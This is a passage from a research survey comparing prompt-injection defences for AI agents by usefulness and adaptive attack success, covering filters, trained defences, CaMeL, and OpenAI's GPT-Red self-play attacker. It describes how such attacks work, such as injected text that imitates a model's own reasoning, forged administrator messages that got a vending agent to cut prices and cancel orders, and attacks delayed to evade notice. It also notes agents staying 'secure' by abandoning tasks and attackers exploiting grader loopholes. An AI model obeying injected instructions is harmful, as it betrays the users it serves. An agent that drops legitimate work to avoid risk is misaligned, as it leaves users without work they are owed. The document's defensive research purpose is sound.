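To compare defences fairly, a tester runs each one on the same model and user tasks, against the same kind of attacker with the same limit on attempts. The attacker has to adapt to each defence separately, because attacks developed against one filter are static attacks against another. The tester can plot each defence with benign utility on one axis and adaptive ASR on the other. A defence is dominated if another has both higher benign utility and lower adaptive ASR. There is no reason to choose a dominated defence, however much weight a formula such as D-SEC's gives to usefulness.

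Many defences have a threshold that makes them stricter or more lenient, which changes both utility and ASR. Suppose that at their default settings, filter A leaves the assistant with 80 per cent utility and a 60 per cent ASR, and filter B leaves it with 65 per cent utility and a 45 per cent ASR. A is more useful, but B is more secure. If a stricter threshold moves A to 70 per cent utility and a 40 per cent ASR, A becomes better on both measures, so even a cautious developer should prefer it. The tester should therefore repeat the attack at several thresholds.

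This plot leaves out some drawbacks. MELON runs the agent a second time, which roughly doubles the number of model calls the developer pays for and may delay the answer. Other defences interrupt the user. When Li and colleagues ran their AgentDyn benchmark, agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, for example before requesting a one-time passcode by email. The tasks failed because nobody was there to answer, so the researchers told the agents to finish without asking. This made the utility figures more meaningful, but it also removed the interruptions and any protection the questions gave. A tester could instead simulate the user's answers and report the delay, the price and the number of questions per completed task.

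### Prompts, filters and repeated runs

Nasr and colleagues come close to a fair comparison because they ran seven defences on the same four models against the same search attack. They also measured benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. The table gives the results for two of the models. It omits the static-attack column for GPT-5 Mini because that attack never succeeded against it.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: benign utility | Gemini: static ASR | Gemini: adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini: benign utility | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive ASR |
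|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 81% |

On Gemini, MELON lowers utility by 16 percentage points and reduces the static attack's success rate to zero, which looks worthwhile if the developer considers only that attack. However, it reduces the search attack's success rate by only 11 points. PIGuard reduces that rate by 29 points but lowers utility by 35 points.

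On Gemini, PIGuard, MELON, Model Armor and Protect AI all give less protection than refusing tasks at random would for the same loss of utility. Suppose the developer used no filter, but had the assistant permanently decline 47 per cent of user tasks, chosen at random. Utility would fall from 74 to 39 per cent, the same as with PIGuard. The attacker would still succeed on every task the assistant accepted, so the ASR would be 53 per cent, compared with PIGuard's 71. On GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard and Model Armor do slightly better than random refusal, while MELON and Protect AI still do worse. The comparison is rough, because the ASRs come from 80 scenarios that leave out AgentDojo's banking tasks, and Protect AI's come from even fewer.

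On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting does at least as well as almost every other option on both security and usefulness, and better on at least one. PromptGuard is an exception only because the agent completed one more of the 97 tasks with it than with Spotlighting, even though PromptGuard gave no protection. A difference of one task is too small to matter, and the search attack's results varied a lot between runs, so testers should treat points this close together as ties. The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama 3.3 70B, Spotlighting reduced utility from 57 to 39 per cent and left the adaptive ASR at 99 per cent.

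These results cover only one setting of each filter. More lenient thresholds would probably recover some of the lost utility, but Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would still provide their modest protection if developers tuned them to an acceptable false-alarm rate. A filter strict enough to catch attacks disguised as office notices would also block more legitimate mail, and its false alarms would add up over an agent's many tool calls.

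### Training that damages the model, and training that doesn't

A trained defence needs no extra computation when the model runs, but training can impair abilities unrelated to attacks. SecAlign, an earlier version of MetaSecAlign, is one such defence. Its designers inserted an instruction into the data for each training example, then trained the model to prefer an answer to the user's request over one to the inserted instruction. They reported almost no loss of utility.

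Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025; not the Chen and colleagues who built AutoInject) tested SecAlign on larger models and on agents in *Meta-SecAlign*. SecAlign reduced Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility on AgentDojo from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. The training examples had always placed the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. When an agent starts a task, the last instruction is often the user's request, which follows the system prompt. The model ignored that request and returned an empty answer.

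Chen and colleagues placed about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and replaced the training targets from an old dataset with answers written by the original model. Utility on AgentDojo was 84.5 per cent with both changes but only 15.5 per cent with either one alone. The two versions with a single change had a static ASR of zero, compared with 1.9 per cent for the final version, so a developer who looked only at security would have chosen a much less useful model.

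The final version is far more useful than the undefended Llama 3.3 70B, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. The training happened to remove both faults, but it lowered AgentDojo utility by between one and about two points on three other models. For Qwen3.6-27B, utility fell from 89.7 to 87.6 per cent while the static ASR fell from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent.

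The training can also help models handle text that contains commands. Chen and colleagues asked the models to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out. The trained Llama model paraphrased correctly 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 19.8 per cent for the original. An email assistant needs this skill to summarise a manager's request.

Developers can adjust the defence after training, as they can adjust a filter's threshold. Training adds changes to the model's weights, and a multiplier controls how strongly they apply. As Chen and colleagues increased the multiplier, the average success rate of static attacks fell steadily and average utility declined only slightly. Nobody has published the same measurements for adaptive attacks, which would be more useful.

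MetaSecAlign does much worse against attackers who adapt. GCG, with access to the weights, succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter version in 47.1 per cent of cases on a text benchmark, compared with 98.1 per cent for the undefended model. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack succeeded in 96 per cent of agent scenarios against MetaSecAlign and 100 per cent against the original Llama. MetaSecAlign's utility was 73 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the original, so nearly all of its improvement in these tests was in usefulness.

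### Marking the answer word by word

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, argue that earlier training methods failed against adaptive attacks because they scored each answer as a whole. For example, a user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the source text contains an instruction to add a sentence about winter. The model explains biodiversity correctly and then adds the sentence. A single score for this answer doesn't show which part was wrong.

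SecOPD (Secure On-Policy Distillation) gives a mark to every token. The model in training writes an answer to the attacked input. A frozen copy of the original model then receives the same input without the injection, and the software calculates how likely this copy would have been to write each token of the answer. The mark, or advantage, for a token is:

*A* = log(probability from the frozen copy, clean input) − log(probability from the model in training, attacked input)

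If both models give a word in the explanation a probability of 0.5, the word's advantage is zero and the training doesn't push its probability up or down. At the start of the sentence about winter, the model in training gives the next word a probability of 0.5, but the copy gives it 0.001, because nothing in the copy's input calls for mentioning winter. The advantage is about −6.2, so the training makes that word much less likely. The copy never receives an attack, so it doesn't need to resist one.

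Peng and colleagues trained three defended versions of Qwen3.6-27B on the same 19,000 examples. One used MetaSecAlign's method, another used GRPO with a single reward for each answer, and the third used SecOPD. They then trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version and allowed it ten attempts per case. They ran these adaptive attacks on SEP, a benchmark in which the attacker tries to make the model carry out an extra instruction during an ordinary text task.

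| Training | Utility on SEP | Static ASR on SEP | Adaptive ASR on SEP | Utility on AgentDojo | Static ASR on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 92.8% | 26.7% |
| MetaSecAlign | 89.3% | 28.9% | 94.0% | 92.8% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 79.5% | 15.0% | 61.2% | 82.5% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 88.6% | 1.3% | 9.0% | 90.7% | 4.7% |

On SEP, SecOPD improves on both GRPO and the undefended model without giving up security or utility. MetaSecAlign's utility is 0.7 points higher than SecOPD's, but its ASR is 94 per cent, which few developers would accept for that gain. Averaged over seven benchmarks, SecOPD's utility is 88.1 per cent, the same as the undefended model's. These results are the best evidence so far that a defence can greatly reduce an adaptive ASR with almost no loss of usefulness.

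The evidence covers one attack method, which the defence's designers ran on text tasks. SecOPD's AgentDojo result comes from static attacks, and MetaSecAlign had a similar static result before a search attack broke it. GRPO has the lowest static attack success rate on AgentDojo. Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two judge models, asked three times each, agreed every time, which prevents false successes but may miss real ones.

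The equal averages also don't show some changes in behaviour. Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model solved and the SecOPD model was marked wrong on. In 12 of them, the SecOPD model's answer was correct but the scoring software had misread it. In 20 others, the model switched to an unrelated problem or gave a corrupted final answer, and in ten it stopped before finishing. Only four failures came from faulty reasoning. Overall, the SecOPD model still scored slightly higher than the undefended model on this mathematics test.

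SecOPD may also make the agent harder to monitor. It trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so the model's written reasoning never mentions an attack. A developer who relies on that reasoning to detect attacks would lose a source of warnings.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Training makes a model less likely to obey an outsider. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, who also built AgentDojo, proposes CaMeL, a defence that limits what can happen if the model does obey. CaMeL combines planning first with dividing the work between a privileged and a quarantined model.

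Suppose the user says, "Find the date in the plumber's latest email and send it to my landlord." CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. The program finds the plumber's latest email, extracts a date, looks up the landlord's address in the contacts, and sends the date there.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the plumber's email in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
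3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. The date came from the plumber's email, so anything calculated from it carries the same label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against written policies. One policy might allow the assistant to send text from an email only to an address that came from the user or the contacts.

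The plumber's email can't add a step to the program or change the landlord's address, however persuasive it is. Because no model has to recognise the attack, rewriting the email hundreds of times doesn't help the attacker. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly and the policies cover every harmful action. Nasr and colleagues didn't test such designs, but they note that these suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness.

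CaMeL's guarantee does not cover some attacks. As with other designs that plan first, the sender of an email can still corrupt the content, for instance by giving a false date. If the program contains a choice, such as replying only when the email is urgent, the sender can influence that choice. CaMeL also does not protect against harmful instructions from the user.

In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested other defences against false information by planting wrong answers in documents that a model used to answer factual questions. This static attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard, and 58 per cent of the time with SecAlign++, a trained model of the same family as MetaSecAlign. The planted text need not contain any instruction for a filter to detect, so a defence against this attack would have to check whether the documents are true.

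Li and colleagues describe CaMeL as having a near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo while keeping utility high. On their own benchmark, no attack against CaMeL succeeded, but it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison.

### Success on one benchmark and failure on another

AgentDyn's 60 tasks all depend on helpful instructions from outsiders and take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. The table shows Li and colleagues' results with GPT-4o, except in the MetaSecAlign row, which isn't directly comparable because MetaSecAlign is a separate model based on Llama. All the attack success rates (ASRs) are for static attacks.

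| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Static ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63% | 56% | 31% |
| Spotlighting | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Tool Filter | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaSecAlign (Llama) | 55% | 53% | 9% |

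The defences that protect GPT-4o let it complete at most 30 per cent of the tasks, while those that keep it useful add little protection. Tool Filter, which selects the agent's tools before the agent reads any outside data, did well on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the original request and that the agent needed later. Progent updates the agent's permissions during the task, but its mistakes built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. PromptGuard 2 keeps benign utility high, but when it detects an attack it discards the tool's whole output, which often includes something the agent needs.

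DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a second component can approve departures from it. It completed 30 per cent of the tasks, with a static ASR of 1 per cent, so it dominates Protect AI, PIGuard, Tool Filter and Progent in this test. Li and colleagues used older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on AgentDojo's well-known attack template. This made the static ASRs more informative, but an adaptive attacker could still succeed much more often.

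CaMeL's score of zero may understate what the design can do. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn experiments because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. This is itself a drawback, since developers have to write and maintain these policies for every product. The same study classified AgentDyn's 60 user requests and found that 12 leave the action open, 30 leave only the details open, and 18 are fully specified. A planner might be expected to complete some of those 18, though even a fully specified request can need an unplanned step, such as logging in before paying. The score therefore doesn't show whether missing policies or the fixed plan caused the failures.

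Geng and colleagues found similar reversals on text tasks. They used their platform, PIArena, to test eight defences on 13 datasets of questions, summaries, document searches and code. The attacker wanted the target model to include a phishing link, advertise a product, or falsely report that the user's access had expired or the system had failed. The static attack combined several well-known tricks. For the adaptive attack, a small language model rewrote the injection using ten strategies. If none worked, it made the text subtler when the defence had detected it and more forceful when the target model had ignored it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets.

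| Defence | Benign utility | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 1% |

If the developer plots utility against the static ASR, PISanitizer beats almost every other defence. It removes suspicious text before the model reads it, and appears to stop nearly all attacks without reducing utility. Only Attention Tracker has a lower static ASR, and it makes the model nearly useless. With the adaptive ASR, PISanitizer's advantage mostly disappears, and a developer who cares about security might prefer SecAlign++ despite its lower utility. SecAlign++ dominates Data Sentinel, and PIGuard dominates PromptGuard,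 but four other defences remain reasonable choices, depending on how much utility a developer would give up. The result for PISanitizer is especially credible because Geng, who led the study, also helped to build that defence.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Data Sentinel barely reduced utility on short question-answering tasks, but when the task was to find a passage in a long document, it cut utility from 100 to 8 per cent because it flagged so many harmless documents. A developer who tested it only on short texts would have missed this.

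The same happened on agent benchmarks, where Geng and colleagues used only static attacks. With DataFilter, another defence that removes suspicious text, utility was 68 per cent on AgentDojo, 25 per cent on AgentDyn and 6 per cent on WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks. PISanitizer reduced the ASR from 42 to 7 per cent on AgentDojo but did not reduce it on WASP, where the ASR was 37 per cent without PISanitizer and 38 per cent with it.

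A defence can appear to reduce usefulness when the difference comes from the underlying model. Geng and colleagues report 19 per cent utility on AgentDojo for SecAlign++, compared with 52 per cent for no defence. They used GPT-4o for the undefended agent, but SecAlign++ changes a model's own weights, so it presumably ran on a different model. Some of the gap may therefore come from that model being weaker, and the same could be true of SecAlign++'s lower utility in the table above.

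Even the wording of a static attack can change which of two defences looks safer. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand so that each harmful step appeared to be part of a normal workflow. They kept the attacker's goal, the target tool and the position of the text the same. The attack success rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent for MetaSecAlign, from 15 to 33 per cent for PIGuard, and from 8 to 54 per cent for TSGuard, a filter that had looked safer than PIGuard on the original attacks.

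### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Chen and colleagues' work shows that developers can sometimes improve both utility and security, although they say that every defence involves a natural trade-off between the two. SecAlign's loss of utility came from a flaw in its training data, and correcting the flaw restored the model's utility with little loss of protection against static attacks. SecOPD's results suggest that better training can also help a model resist at least one strong adaptive attack without lowering its average utility. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker to try to improve its security.

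The training reward can also discourage the model from staying safe by refusing tasks. Yang and colleagues reward their model separately for resisting an injection and for making progress on the user's task, so it gets a lower reward if it stays safe by abandoning the task. They report 83.1 per cent utility under attack on existing benchmarks, compared with 60.2 per cent for the best rival defence.

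More capable models may also be both more secure and more useful, but the evidence is mixed and comes from static attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro completed 92.8 per cent of AgentDojo's user tasks, with a static ASR of 2.3 per cent. The older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.9 per cent, with a static ASR of 27.9 per cent. But on SEP's text tasks the newer model was hardly more secure, with an ASR of 74.6 per cent compared with 76.9 per cent. Google may have trained it to resist injections specifically in agents, or may have trained it on AgentDojo's familiar template.

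Narrower permissions can add protection with almost no loss of usefulness. If the email assistant can write only to the user's contacts, an attack that sends a document to a stranger will fail however the attacker words it, and a user who never writes to strangers loses nothing. The loss depends on how often users need the permission the developer removed. This explains how CaMeL can do well on AgentDojo, where few tasks require a change of plan, and fail completely on AgentDyn.

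Security and usefulness still conflict when the user's task requires the agent to act on an outsider's instructions. Suppose a shop's checkout page tells the agent to log in before paying, and a criminal's copy of the page says the same. If the defence has no information that distinguishes the two pages, it must treat them alike, however good the model or its training. Let *p* be the probability that the agent follows the instruction. The agent can then complete at most a share *p* of the legitimate purchases, and it will give its password to the criminal with probability *p*. Lowering *p* reduces the chance of giving away the password and the limit on completed purchases equally.

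More information can help a defence tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones. Li and colleagues point out that an instruction in a website's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review, and that an email from a company's own domain deserves more than one from a personal account. The defence can check the web address, or ask the user, who may know whether they have an account with the shop. But checking the source only helps if the attacker can't write there, and asking the user brings back the interruptions that Li and colleagues had to switch off.

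Training alone doesn't settle whose instructions to trust. MetaSecAlign and SecOPD rely on the software to label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted before the model receives it, and Peng and colleagues say they can't protect an agent that has to work this out from context. If the user says "do whatever my manager needs this morning", the manager's email is untrusted text that the assistant has to obey. A developer can let the assistant prepare the reply and attach the contract, then have it ask the user to approve the message before sending. This keeps most of the usefulness and adds only one question for the user, but it works only if the user reads the message before approving it.

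## How do successful attacks become fixes, and do the fixes last?

When a test finds an email that fools the assistant, the developer can block that email at once, but an attacker will write another. A fix lasts only if it deals with the weakness the email exploited, and the developer has to attack the application again to find out whether it does. The work therefore takes the form of a hardening loop:

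1. Find an attack that works on the current version.
2. Run it again to see how reliably it works.
3. Find out from the logs which parts of the application failed.
4. Choose a fix.
5. Replay every attack saved from earlier rounds.
6. Run benign tests, with a limit on the acceptable loss that the developer set in advance.
7. Attack the fixed version with a fresh search.

### From a successful attack to a fix

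Suppose a search finds an email that makes the assistant send a contract to a stranger. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same email may work on one run and fail on the next. The developer runs it 20 times and it works six times. If it then fails all 20 times after a fix, the fix almost certainly helped, because an email with a 30 per cent chance of success would fail 20 times in a row less than once in a thousand tries. But an email that works 5 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row with no fix at all, so the developer needs many more runs before and after the fix to tell whether it helped.

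The logs usually show several failures. In this case the filter let the email through, the model treated it as an instruction, and the email tool accepted an address the user had never written to. The developer could act on any of these.

| Fix | Who can make it | What it stops | Likely harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the filter with this email as an example | Application developer | Close copies, and perhaps some other emails | False alarms on similar business emails |
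| Warn the model in the system prompt | Application developer | Attacks on which the model heeds the warning | Some real requests from colleagues go unanswered |
| Allow messages only to the user's contacts | Application developer | Any attack that writes to a stranger, however it is worded | The user can't write to new people |
| Ask the user to approve the recipient and the attachment | Application developer | Attacks that the user notices | One more question for each message |
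| Train the model on this attack and others like it | Whoever controls the model's weights | Similar attacks, to an extent that only tests can show | Possible changes to any task |

Most developers rent a model from another company and can change everything around it but not its weights. If the model itself follows instructions too readily, they can only report the attack and wait for a new version. The model's provider can retrain it but can't impose a rule limiting it to a user's contacts, because the same model also runs shopping agents and coding tools.

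### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

In regression testing, software developers keep a test for every fault they have repaired and rerun it after each change, in case the fault comes back. For the email assistant, each regression test is a saved attack with its user request and simulated accounts. These tests take little compute to run and catch some serious mistakes, such as a new system prompt that leaves out an old warning. They can't show that a fix works on other attacks, as the invented results below illustrate. Each fresh search covers the same 100 scenarios, and the team saves one attack for each scenario where the search succeeds.

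| Version | Saved attacks that still work | Scenarios broken by a fresh search | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | – | 40 of 100 | 82% |
| 2. Filter retrained on the saved attacks | 0 of 40 | 37 of 100 | 81% |
| 3. Messages only to contacts | 0 of 77 | 12 of 100 | 80% |
| 4. Much stricter filter | 0 of 89 | 10 of 100 | 71% |

A team that only replayed its saved attacks would think version 2 had solved the problem, but the new filter did almost nothing against an attacker who starts again. The rule in version 3 helped much more because it doesn't depend on how the email is worded. The remaining 12 attacks might delete files or write to someone the user knows.

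The team had decided beforehand that no version could complete more than three percentage points fewer tasks than the original, so it rejects version 4. Setting the limit first matters because a team that has just spent a week on a fix will be tempted to accept the lost tasks. The team should also compare each version with the original, not the previous one. If ten fixes each lost 2 per cent of the tasks the previous version completed, each would pass a comparison with that version, but together they would lose about 18 per cent. In a benchmark the size of AgentDojo, three points is only three tasks, a difference that random variation could produce, so the team has to run each task several times.

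### Google's programme

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows much the same sequence for a model. It tests defences with non-adaptive attacks, then with adaptive ones, and then turns to adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked examples. It also covers adaptive tests of Gemini 2.5 and combinations of the training with other defences. In its summary of the work, Google DeepMind (2025) says it automated the attacks because finding weaknesses by hand is slow and the models change quickly. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the company trained Gemini on a wide range of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones might not resist others.

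Google also makes fixes outside the model. For Workspace, its set of office applications, Google collects new attacks through internal and external programmes, including work by specialists who simulate attackers. It catalogues these attacks to improve the applications' defences.

An automated attacker can supply thousands of training examples that are all versions of one idea. Damianakis and Psounis, citing Google's safety report, write that for Gemini 4, released in 2026, the company rewarded its attacking system for finding new manipulation techniques instead of new wordings. They add that Google has published neither its list of techniques nor how many of them the search covered. Outsiders therefore can't tell how varied the attacks were, or whether they would agree with Google about which attacks count as different.

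### OpenAI's browser agent

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it updates the agent in its Atlas browser. The company trained a language model with reinforcement learning to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the model sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns all the agent's actions and written reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outsiders.

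OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to the attacks that currently work. It also studies records of successful attacks for faults outside the model, which it can fix by changing the monitoring, the safety instructions in the context or other safeguards. When it sees a new method in real attacks, it can imitate that method in the same process. One round uncovered a new class of attacks, and OpenAI responded by retraining the agent, strengthening the safeguards around it and releasing the new version to all Atlas users.

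The attacker found strategies that had not come up in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and some of them led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. This is good evidence that the search is useful, but there is much less evidence about the fixes, because OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after the update and did not report how it affected ordinary browsing. OpenAI advised users to stay logged out of websites where possible, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as asking the agent to handle all their email. Each of these reduces the harm an attack can do, but staying logged out and avoiding broad instructions also make the agent less useful.

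### GPT-Red: training the attacker and the defenders together

OpenAI's next account was much fuller. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues described GPT-Red, an attacking model that they trained at the same time as the models it attacked, a method known as self-play. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The software picks an ordinary task, such as finding a document or fixing a program, and one of several defending models.
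2. It decides where the attacker may write, usually in one tool response, and sets a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defending model, studies the results and submits a final attack.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is zero.
5. The defending model continues its task from the point where the attack appears.
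6. The software rewards both models according to the outcome and updates them.

The attacker earns its reward if a valid attack reaches its goal. The defending model has to resist the attack and finish the original task, so a model that stays secure by abandoning the task meets only part of the training objective.

The validity checks limit the attacker to what a real outsider could do. Someone who controls a web page, for example, can change its text but not how the agent's search tool works. Some checks are conventional programs and others are language models. They can require an attack to keep the format of the tool response or stay under a certain length. When the attacker replaces an image, such as a scanned receipt, the new image must still contain the facts the user asked for. Otherwise, the defending model could fail its task simply because the information was gone.

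Some flawed successes are harder to exclude. In one case, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the grading program treated Chinese characters as a violation, so an attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit ambiguities like this. Asking for a reply in Chinese does no harm, and a defending model trained on enough such "attacks" could learn to refuse ordinary requests in Chinese.

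In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Using many defending models, each hard to fool in a different way, encouraged it to look for each model's particular weaknesses. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer. The attacker also did worse against models it hadn't trained against if the defending models couldn't learn during training.

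A smaller experiment supports training both the attacker and the defender. Wallace and colleagues trained defending models against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model given instructions, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the most robust defending models and did so fastest. Its success rate rose and fell during training as the defending model learned to resist one strategy and the attacker switched to another.

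The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the RL stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Few other developers could repeat that. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it wrote one attack without testing it, and better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

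GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers on Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red included false data to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. A developer could fix this fault without retraining any model, by having ordinary software check who sent a message before the agent can change a price.

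### How robust is GPT-5.6?

OpenAI had used GPT-Red's predecessors in training since GPT-5.2, and it trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's own attacks. Wallace and colleagues tested the resulting model in several ways.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake-reasoning attacks | Attacks collected from an attacker that specialised in them | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
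| Held-out attacks and tasks | The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one set of tasks from each area, and all agentic coding tasks | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Competition scenarios with new attacks | GPT-Red attacked each model afresh | ASR below 4% |
| Competition scenarios with the human attacks | A fixed set written by people | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |

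In a fake-reasoning attack, the planted text imitates the notes a model writes to itself while it works. The notes may cite an invented policy and conclude that the model should run a certain command. The model then continues as though it had reached that conclusion itself. The improvement from 5.2 to 95.9 per cent is the largest in the study, but OpenAI already knew about this strategy and had an attacker for it. This result resembles the column of saved attacks in the invented table, though the texts came from a separate collection.

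For the harder, held-out tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole sets of tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 improved on all of these tests, so it had done more than memorise the training attacks. About one attack in nine still succeeded in the best case, and possibly nearly half in the worst. Some of those failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring 100 per cent on some tests. The test attacks were also the ones that had worked best before, so the model failed more often than it would against typical attacks.

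The fresh attacks on the competition scenarios come closest to the last step of the hardening loop. GPT-Red could test its draft attacks, and the models lacked the filters and other safeguards that surround OpenAI's products, which made them easier to attack than the products. The figure of less than 4 per cent is an average over attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red could break with repeated attempts may be higher. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks in training, so a different attacker might do better against GPT-5.6, even with less computing power, if it tried something GPT-Red tends not to.

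OpenAI ran all these tests itself, and it built the model, the attacker and most of the test sets. It also didn't train a version of GPT-5.6 without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the gain over GPT-5.1 may come from other improvements made between the two versions. The smaller self-play experiment makes it likely that GPT-Red contributed, but doesn't show how much.

The results also don't show how the training affected ordinary users. Wallace and colleagues say they built tests of over-refusal, but their paper doesn't report the results. Rewarding the defending model for finishing its task should have helped, but when Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy, the version with slightly better security was less helpful. Without the over-refusal results, a developer can't tell how GPT-5.6 balances security and usefulness and has to run their own benign tests.

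### When the training attacks are too narrow

CODEL, which Yang and colleagues trained to resist injections while continuing the user's task, shows on a small scale what happens when the attacks stop changing. In the full version, an attacking program searches in each round for injections that beat the current defending model, and the model then trains on them. A quarter of the training prompts contain no attack. The search favours attacks that take effect late. For example, if the email assistant reads a malicious email at its second step, takes three sensible steps and sends the contract at its sixth, the delay is four steps. These attacks are harder to notice because nothing unusual happens when the agent reads the malicious text.

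Yang and colleagues first ran the training with a fixed set of AgentDojo attacks. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 40.4 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds and eventually reached zero, at which point the model had nothing left to learn from them. With an attacker that kept searching for new attacks, the ASR fell more slowly and less evenly, from 29.4 to 3.2 per cent over ten rounds. The model trained against this attacker nevertheless did better when both models were tested on AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded against it in 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 9.7 per cent for the model trained on fixed attacks. It also completed more of the user's tasks when there was no attack, 77.9 per cent compared with 70.4.

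A falling ASR in this kind of training could also mean that the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. To check, Yang and colleagues stopped updating the defending model and let the search continue. The ASR rose from 27.3 to 66.2 per cent, so the attacker could still improve against a fixed model. Without the preference for delayed attacks, the ASR levelled off at about 51 per cent.

The more demanding test used two outside attack programs, AutoDojo and ASPI, which adapt to the defence they face. They succeeded against CODEL in 8.1 and 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 per cent for MetaSecAlign, the best of the other defences in that test. CODEL's protection therefore carried over to attackers it had not trained against, but they succeeded roughly three or four times as often as its own attacker did at the end of training (3.2 per cent). The tests differ in other ways,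 so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is still a reason to be careful with any robustness figure measured using the training attacker, including the one for GPT-5.6.

Training on attacks can even make a model weaker against others. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the He and colleagues who built ASPIRE) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on static attacks and examples from RL-Hammer, the RL attacker that PISmith outperformed. RL-Hammer's attacks were concentrated on two templates. After the training, the ASR for a family of attacks that the training had not included rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent.

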